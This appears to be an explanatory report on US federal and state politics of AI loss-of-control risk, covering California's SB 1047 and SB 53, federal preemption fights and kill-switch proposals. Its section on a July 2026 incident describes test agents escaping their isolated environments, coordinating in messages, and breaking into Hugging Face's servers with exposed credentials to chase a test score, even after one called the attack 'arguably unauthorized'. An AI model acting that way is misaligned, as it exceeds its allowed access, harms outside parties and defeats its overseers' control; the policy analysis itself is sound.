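# Federal and state politics of AI loss-of-control risk in the United States, and what shapes public concern

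## Legal powers and the meaning of loss of control

The most capable artificial intelligence systems, known as frontier models, come from a small number of companies, many of them in California. Since 2023, American officials have argued over whether government should make those companies guard against loss of control, the danger that a model might act against its makers' wishes and that they might be unable to stop it. They disagree about how real the danger is and about who may legislate on it. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. Several states have, and in 2025 and 2026 the White House tried to stop them. In September 2026, President Donald Trump called warnings of AI escaping human control a hoax, while governors and legislators of both parties were passing or proposing laws to address that risk.

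### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that nobody can enforce or comply with a law on frontier models unless people can determine which models it covers. Most American drafters use a computation threshold, defining a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose developer used more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train it. California's 2025 law, SB 53, uses that figure. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, evidently means the same figure, although its printed text reads "10✖26". The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, instead covers systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing.

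Computation is a convenient legal proxy for a model's danger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it does not measure danger directly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from refinements after the main training run and from extra computing while a model works on an answer. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the computing used for refinements but not the computing used to answer, so a model could in principle become more capable without getting closer to the threshold.

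"Catastrophic risk" has a fairly settled legal meaning. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California, New York and Illinois use virtually identical wording to define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The term therefore covers both helping someone build a weapon and evading control, which are very different failures, so a politician who supports a "catastrophic risk" law may mainly have bioterrorism in mind.

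### What loss of control is, and what it is not

The label "AI safety" covers an even wider range of issues. In June 2026 a bipartisan group of House members released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's contents as rules for frontier models, disclosure of AI-related mass layoffs, and a study of content moderation. ZwillGen (2025) observed that state bills on frontier models were moving alongside bills on companion chatbots and mental health treatment.

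The *International AI Safety Report* sorts AI risks into malicious use, systemic risks and malfunctions. In malicious use, a person uses a working system to do harm, such as running a scam or making a weapon. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from the spread of systems that may be doing exactly what their makers intended. The report counts loss of control as a malfunction, in which the system itself goes wrong. A chatbot that harms a child may be malfunctioning, or it may be holding the user's attention as its designers intended. In either case the company can switch it off, and the political problem is making the company do so.

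Even within that narrow category, definitions of loss of control differ. The *International AI Safety Report* defines it as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Its experts judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) sets a lower bar, requiring only that a model depart from its authorized limits so far that a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the result. The AI Kill Switch Act sets the lowest bar, under which a covered system need only pursue, outside structured testing, a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this definition might cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug.

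Most of the political argument requires an intermediate definition of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user in ways they cannot promptly stop or correct. This definition excludes the coding assistant, because its user can restore the test, but it does not require a permanent escape.

### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The test environments were supposed to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on test problems got around both restrictions, leaving each other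 messages and searching the internet for answers. This led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. From July 10, without human direction, they used exposed login credentials and security flaws to get into dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

The agents carried out the attack in pursuit of a test score. Hugging Face's own investigation, which Fortune (2026) covered on July 29, led one of its employees to conclude that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI found that its models had never correctly solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and that these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another during the attack. Some agents already had the answer they needed but kept going for days because they had misjudged how OpenAI graded the test. The attack continued even after one agent wrote in its reasoning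 that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized".

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, its staff connected the alarm to the break-in the next day, and OpenAI (2026) announced its role on July 21. It could have known sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on the company's technical report, said that OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments.

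Hugging Face and OpenAI have both published accounts of the attack. The security firm CrowdStrike worked with OpenAI to check OpenAI's account, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on August 26. OpenAI had requested that analysis and limited it to July 7 through 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders depend much more heavily on OpenAI's word for the weeks before and the days after that period.

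Whether the attack was a loss of control depends on the definition. Under the strict standard of the *International AI Safety Report* it was not, because OpenAI regained control once it investigated. California's law requires a loss of control to be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury, and none of these accounts describes either. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* noted that the AI Kill Switch Act also seems to exclude the attack, because it exempts structured testing, but this is arguable. The bill defines red-teaming, one form of such testing, as taking place "in a controlled environment", and a lawyer could say that agents on another company's servers had left that environment. The FRONTIER Act makes loss of control reportable even if it causes no harm, but does not define the phrase. *Congress moves at tech pace*,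 a forum commentary by a self-declared non-lawyer, reads the phrase as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment.

Under the middle definition, the attack probably counts as loss of control. The agents acted against OpenAI's intent for more than a week before anyone there intervened. A skeptic can fairly object that OpenAI failed to notice the agents, rather than trying and failing to stop them. That distinction is more reassuring if one expects companies to notice next time.

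### Who can make the rules

Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists, but its power over interstate commerce covers practically any company that sells AI across the country. States have a general power to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents, known as the police power, and an AI safety law is an ordinary use of it. Congress can override such a law by statute. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), however, its members had reached no consensus on a federal framework as of late July 2026, which left AI to state laws and general-purpose statutes.

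A president cannot make laws. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress had given him that power. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can burden a private company only where the law already lets the agency do so. It cannot repeal a state statute, so Executive Order 14365, Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, relies on lawsuits and conditions on federal money.

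Existing export law can still take an AI product off the domestic market. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two models made by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody, including Americans, according to Tom's Hardware. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. This use of export controls had little to do with whether anyone could control the models. The AI Kill Switch Act would address loss of control directly by letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after it happens, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for a company that disobeyed.

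### Preemption, with one audit rule

A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. This is called preemption, and most of the fight over state AI laws is about how much of it Congress should enact. Congress could, for example, preempt a state law requiring every frontier developer to hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether the company follows its own safety plan.

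Congress could expressly preempt state law by passing a statute that includes the sentence "no state may require an audit of a frontier developer". LegiSource's *Federal Law as Law of the Land* describes express preemption as explicit language stating the intent to displace state law. States could no longer require the annual audit, and a court would only have to decide how broadly the ban applies.

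Congress could also leave the states unmentioned but forbid developers, for security reasons, to show certain files to outsiders. If a state required its auditor to see those files, no company could obey both laws, and federal law would override the state's rule. This is called conflict preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, explains a looser form, in which a state law is preempted because it obstructs a federal purpose. Suppose Congress required an audit every two years, without mentioning the states, and a state required one every year. A developer could obey both laws by holding annual audits, so to escape the state's rule it would have to persuade a judge that Congress had chosen two years as a deliberate limit. It might well lose, so a company that wants certainty has good reason to lobby for a clause that expressly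 preempts state law.

Ceiling and floor preemption differ in how much room Congress leaves the states. Under ceiling preemption, a federal law that requires an audit every two years also bars states from requiring more, so it overrides a state's annual audit rule. Under floor preemption, states may require more, so the annual rule survives, but the federal law overrides a state rule that requires an audit only every five years. ChangeLab Solutions gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, since states may set stricter water standards than the federal ones but not weaker ones. These categories overlap with the earlier ones. Duke University (2022), for example, describes floor preemption as an express clause with an exception for stricter state laws.

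The terms "floor" and "ceiling" are now used in politics too. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling".

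### Why one state's law reaches the whole country

A frontier developer has much less reason than a car maker to build a separate version for California, because it trains one model at enormous cost and sells it everywhere. A safety plan for that model in California therefore also covers it in Ohio. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, without specifying where. A company could avoid the law only by cutting its ties to California, which has the largest state economy in the country and is where several of the main developers have their headquarters. The law firm Latham & Watkins titled its client alert on SB 53 *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

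Opponents object to state laws on practical and democratic grounds. If many states act, developers face what Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, called a "fifty-state patchwork" in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* makes the related argument that consistent national standards would better support innovation. For frontier models, the three states' definitions match closely, so the practical objection is still mostly a prediction. The democratic objection would apply even if only California acted, because its legislature would be setting policy for companies and users across the country, and a voter in Texas has no say in electing it. Supporters can reply that some state has to go first. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes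 California as a test bed in the absence of federal action.

The Constitution limits how far a state may burden commerce elsewhere, but the limit is looser than opponents of state regulation would like. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of the pork came from other states. That ban applied to sales inside California, so it is less certain that the same reasoning protects a law about how a company develops its product.

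### The federal starting point

The federal government had a rule on frontier models for a time. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told agencies to act on AI in fields from civil rights to employment. Its strictest provision required companies training a frontier model with more than 10^26 operations to report to the government on the training, on how they protected the finished model from theft, and on the results of their safety tests.

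A president cannot, on his own authority, require AI companies to disclose their test results, so Biden based his order on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government direct and survey industry for national defense. Republican critics argued that Congress had never meant the act to be used this way. Under the order, companies had to disclose their results but could still release a model whatever the results were. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reporting regular, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

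Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed agencies to find and undo anything they had done under Biden's order that hindered American leadership in AI. Neither step needed a vote in Congress, because Congress had not created the duty. Eight months later California's governor signed SB 53, which put the 10^26 threshold into state law, effective January 1, 2026.

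## California, from a vetoed bill to a kill-switch order

SB 53 was the second AI safety bill of its kind to reach Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat. In 2024 he vetoed a stricter one, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. In September 2026 he told state officials to work out how California could require that capability.

### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They would also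 have needed a way to turn off the models they directly controlled. The limit to direct control matters because a company usually cannot recall copies that other people run on their own machines. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) adds that the largest developers would have had to submit to outside safety audits.

The bill's supporters thought its requirements were modest. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That understates the bill's audit and liability provisions, but it is a good description of the law Newsom signed a year later.

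The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, according to California Compute's *SB 1047 veto*, and the Assembly passed it by 41 to 9 on August 28, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, owner of the AI company xAI, cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The Chamber of Commerce was among the groups that urged a veto.

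Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous (GZERO Media, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*). He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a risky setting. Still, he agreed with Wiener that the state could not afford to wait for a catastrophe before acting.

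These two objections call for conflicting remedies. The objection that small models can be as dangerous as large ones implies covering more models, which the bill's opponents would have liked even less. The objection that the danger lies in how people use a model implies regulating uses, but it fits loss of control badly because a model can break out of a test before its developer releases it. The size threshold probably didn't decide the veto, since SB 53, which Newsom signed, also covers only models above 10^26 operations. SB 53 differs from SB 1047 much more in what it requires companies to do.

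### What SB 53 requires

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced a panel of experts, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. In March 2025, according to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025), the panel asked lawmakers to consider requiring companies to disclose risks, protecting whistleblowers and setting up an independent third party to evaluate models. The panel published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), that June, and Wiener based SB 53 on it. In an analysis that September, California Legislature staff called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch".

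Amendments that a California Assembly committee described in July 2025 reduced the shutdown requirement to a duty to disclose whether developers could still shut down a model in a critical incident, and the final text dropped that duty too. Senate Republicans had joined a 37–0 vote for an early version in May, according to a later California Legislature analysis. The final version passed the Senate 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after his veto.

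AGORA's copy of the law has two tiers of duties. Anyone who trains a frontier model must report critical safety incidents, publish some basic facts about each new model, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Most other duties fall on "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such a model, and how it secures the model against theft. It must also cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so a vague framework gives it less to comply with, though the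 public can read it. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model. It must send the California Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

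*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind this approach. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise and the evidence changes quickly, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and makes them disclose enough for officials to check. SB 53 is weaker on the checking, because a large developer must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a model but need not use any.

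The whistleblower rules cover employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. Employees in other roles, such as an engineer on an unrelated product team, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

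Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which applies only to large developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and far less for OpenAI, so embarrassment is probably the bigger deterrent.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A large developer's framework therefore has to address that possibility, but only where the evasion could contribute to harm on the scale the definition requires.

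### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, clearly does not fit three of them.

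Loss of control of a frontier model, or unauthorized access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The attack is not known to have killed or injured anyone.

"Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" is a closer fit, but the attack still seems to fall short of it. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is on the law's list of catastrophic conduct. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and the attack exposed a limited amount of private data.

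The fourth kind requires no injury at all, and Jefferson Public Radio's summary of the reporting rule leaves it out. A developer must report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behavior and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Each part of this needs checking against the attack:

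- The agents did subvert OpenAI's controls, since they got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet.
- OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, not trying to elicit an escape, so the exception for tests probably does not apply.
- It is unclear whether the agents used deception. SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques", and getting past a network restriction is not obviously the same as misleading the people who set it up.
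- The attack arguably showed an increased risk of a far larger one. OpenAI could reply that the agents were after a test score and did little damage.

So OpenAI probably did not have to report the attack, although a cautious lawyer might have advised reporting it anyway. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot look up whether the company filed one. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized summary each year.

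Even under a clear duty to report, the state would have learned little from OpenAI that it did not learn from the news. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on July 20, so the 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 4, two weeks after it publicly announced its role. Because the deadline is counted from discovery, even a shorter one would not have helped during the days when the agents were attacking and OpenAI had not noticed. A broader duty could have mattered more for any earlier breakouts that OpenAI's staff noticed but did not act on.

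The attorney general can also seek a penalty under SB 53 when a large developer fails to follow its own published framework, whether or not it had an incident to report. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the attack, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026).

### The order of September 18, 2026

Earlier that September, Newsom had signed two laws about outside checks on AI. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up state certification of independent verification organizations, which have the expertise to assess AI models for safety. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both bills, according to *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026). Neither law requires companies to hire these organizations or auditors,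 so their use depends on companies choosing to hire them or a later law requiring it.

Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought the deadlines for carrying out those laws forward, to May 1, 2027, for the verification organizations' application rules and December 1, 2027, for the auditor registry. It also gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to advise him, with help from outside experts, on four possible changes to the law:

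- placing independent verification organizations inside large developers' labs to carry out periodic audits
- having the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies already file independently verified
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with regular outside tests of whether it works
- widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents"

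The order did not require any company to build a kill switch. Newsom could block a new legal requirement on his own, as he had with his veto, but he needed the legislature to create one.

The request about incidents follows from the gap in SB 53. Newsom wanted the new definition to cover incidents that large developers had recently reported, and TheWrap named the Hugging Face attack as the example. He would have had little reason to ask if his administration had thought the existing definition clearly covered that attack. The simplest fix would be to delete the words "causing death or bodily injury" from the loss-of-control category. But SB 53 never defines loss of control, and under a loose reading, developers could overwhelm the Office of Emergency Services with reports of trivial misbehavior. *Trust but Verify* includes how to sort incident information in its list of design choices California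 still has to make.

The other requests look a lot like SB 1047. Wiener praised the order and said he was glad his 2024 framework was still guiding policy.

### The recommendations and the special session

The agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated the day of the deadline, and Newsom released it on November 18. It goes well beyond the four requests. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists proposals for state safety standards and mandatory testing by licensed auditors. State officials might assign the auditors so that companies could not pick lenient ones. A METR staff member, whose group was one of those that analyzed the Hugging Face attack, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs they want to keep working with.

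The report would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and widen the range of reportable incidents. The wider range matters more than the shorter deadline for a case like the Hugging Face attack.

Under the report's proposals, developers would have to show that they can shut a model down in an emergency, and the state could order a shutdown when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, such an order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

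Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language account of the report, says a shutdown would mean halting training, disabling agents and restricting access, in coordination with the cloud companies whose computers run the model. Outside bodies would periodically check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

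The state would step in only when a developer could not or would not act. An order is well suited to a company that refuses, but it helps much less when a company has tried and failed, unless the cloud provider can cut the power. Neither kind of shutdown measure would have made much difference in July, because OpenAI regained control once it investigated but lacked an earlier warning.

The most novel proposal would give the state the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. The report does not recommend using that power immediately. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, the website of a campaign for faster action, objects that it may be too late by the time the danger is clear.

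All of this needs legislation. In September, Newsom had suggested a special session, in which the legislature meets outside its normal calendar and can pass laws that take effect sooner. In late November he said that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. But the legislature's two-year session ended on November 30, and the new legislature was due to meet for a couple of hours on December 7 and then recess until January 4, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, told Gerardo Zavala of CapRadio that a December session was unlikely, in an interview carried in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026).

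As of December 1, Newsom had not called one. *With Becerra in the wings* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that Newsom planned another executive order for the following week so that agencies could start preparing for laws that had not yet passed. He said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority", so the recommendations have a decent chance of surviving the change of governor. But he has also called the report a starting point, which leaves him room to weaken it.

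### Why Newsom moved

Newsom says the facts changed. His order cites apparent attempts to use AI to create bioweapons, and AI agents that hacked other companies, in some instances undetected for months. This explains much of his shift, because by September 2026 opponents of a shutdown requirement could no longer call the danger hypothetical, as they could in 2024. The order's wording also supports his explanation, since its proposed reporting change closely follows the recent incidents.

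It explains the timing less well. Newsom signed the order eight weeks after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. By then a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown, and the president had dismissed such warnings as a hoax. Jefferson Public Radio attributes Newsom's change of position to growing public alarm over AI.

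Curi points to the 2028 presidential election. Newsom is a presumptive candidate, and in the same week two possible rivals, former Vice President Kamala Harris and Illinois Governor JB Pritzker, also took up AI safety. Although the November recommendations were for a California legislative program, he released them in Washington and called on Congress to adopt them or use them as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Ambition explains why he would want to take the popular side and be seen doing so, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the issue first had to become prominent enough to be worth a trip to Washington.

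The developers' consent probably mattered as much as any other factor. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but endorsed both of the September 2026 bills, after what Curi describes as a shift in its position that month. Amodei's call for a slowdown included third-party monitoring, and Curi notes that the frontier labs were already working toward shutdown capabilities. Newsom had never been hostile to these companies, and The Irish Times reported that earlier in 2026 he promoted a partnership to expand the use of Anthropic's Claude models in state agencies. He had worried about driving away innovation, but he could now ask for audits and kill switches without clashing with the two companies most affected.

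These explanations are hard to separate because the alarm, the campaign and the companies' change of position all came within a few weeks, and the incidents helped cause all three. The November recommendations are a better test than the order was. A state power to halt a model or cap automated AI research goes far beyond the voluntary system in SB 813 and AB 1405. If the developers oppose those provisions and Newsom keeps pushing for them, the developers' consent will look less important as an explanation. But he leaves office in January, so Becerra would face most of the consequences of that fight.

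### The complaint from smaller firms

The developers' support has also made some people suspicious. The Irish Times reports that startup executives have said this kind of regulation may let the top firms set the rules and increase their control over the industry.

This is a weak objection to SB 53. A startup that builds products on someone else's model is not a frontier developer, and a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has only light duties and does not face the civil penalty. Lawmakers had raised that threshold from $100 million in the Assembly committee's July 2025 draft, which favored smaller firms.

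The complaint applies more strongly to bills that may come next. Newsom's office described the November recommendations as baseline standards for "all AI developers", although UA.News' account refers to major developers of advanced models. If the bills follow the broader wording, a small company could have to pay for continuous audits whose cost would be trivial for OpenAI. Even under narrow rules, the largest firms have an advantage in shaping the standards, because SB 53 requires their frameworks to address "industry-consensus best practices" and they are the ones with established practices to offer.

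Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These moves are not evidence of impropriety, and the state has few other places to find people who understand frontier models.

Exempting smaller firms would address the startups' objections, but it would bring back the problem Newsom raised in 2024, that a small, specialized model might be just as dangerous as a large one. In SB 53, the legislature found that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

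## Federal attempts to block state AI laws

In May 2025, the House passed a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models or automated decisions. If the Senate had accepted it, California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035. After the clause failed, the White House tried to block state laws through lawsuits, funding conditions and agency statements.

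### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the moratorium in that year's budget bill because a budget bill passed through a process called reconciliation needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Opponents there can usually block other bills that have fewer than 60 votes. But under the Byrd rule, senators can strike out a provision of a reconciliation bill if its effect on the budget is incidental to its real purpose. A ban on state AI laws with no budget measure attached would have been easy to strike out.

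Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. A state that wanted a share of $500 million in new infrastructure money would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. States could in principle refuse, but critics, including the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, argued that the wording also put at risk the much larger sums states expected from the $42 billion Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which extends internet service.

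Much of the resistance came from the states, including Republican ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) counts 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop the clause. Republican states had passed AI laws on subjects such as deepfakes and child safety, and stood to lose them.

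Cruz tried to save the moratorium by making a deal with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. They agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's likenesses, but only where those laws did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That condition could have made the exemption meaningless, and Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day later. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

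The margin overstates senators' opposition to preemption. Even Cruz voted to remove the clause after the deal collapsed, and by February 2026 he and Obernolte were working on new bills to limit state regulation, according to Mintz's *2026 AI Policy And Semiconductor Outlook* (2026). Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again by November 2025, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). One bill they tried to add it to was the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill that Congress almost always passes. That attempt also failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

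### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed his order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. Its text, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives federal officials several ways to put pressure on states:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It can argue that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are unlawful in some other way.
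- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list must include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- States with laws on that list lose their BEAD "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after they have paid for building networks. Mondaq's *Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape The AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) puts those funds at about $21 billion. Other agencies must consider whether to attach similar conditions to their own grants.
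- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, must explain when the law it enforces preempts state rules on what AI models say.

The funding threat has a legal weakness because the Supreme Court requires Congress to state grant conditions clearly, so that states know what they are accepting, and the 2021 law that created BEAD does not mention state AI laws. The order partly accounts for this by withholding the money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

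The White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. But the order's written exemptions, which cover child safety, most rules on data centers, and a state's own use of AI, limit only what the president's advisers may propose to Congress. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

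The order's exemption list does not include laws against catastrophic risk, but the only state law the order singles out is Colorado's, which dealt with discrimination. SB 53 is vulnerable mainly because it works by requiring companies to publish and report information, so a challenge to compelled disclosure, or a federal disclosure standard, could affect most of it. Mondaq names SB 53 and New York's frontier law among those the Commerce Department might list.

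Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on January 9, 2026, and in April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado. Five months after the task force was set up, the Associated Press found no indication that the White House had carried out its threats to go to court or withhold money. Given the Colorado lawsuit, that finding slightly understated federal action.

### The March 2026 framework

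On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative recommendations that the order had called for, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The framework recommends that Congress preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children and consumers, their zoning powers, and control over how their own agencies use AI. They could not penalize a developer for crimes that a third party commits using its model.

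The proposal that would most affect frontier safety laws is that states should not be allowed to regulate AI development, on the grounds that it is "inherently interstate" and bears on foreign policy and national security. SB 53 regulates development almost by definition. The limit on penalties for a third party's crimes would matter less for loss of control, where the model itself does the damage.

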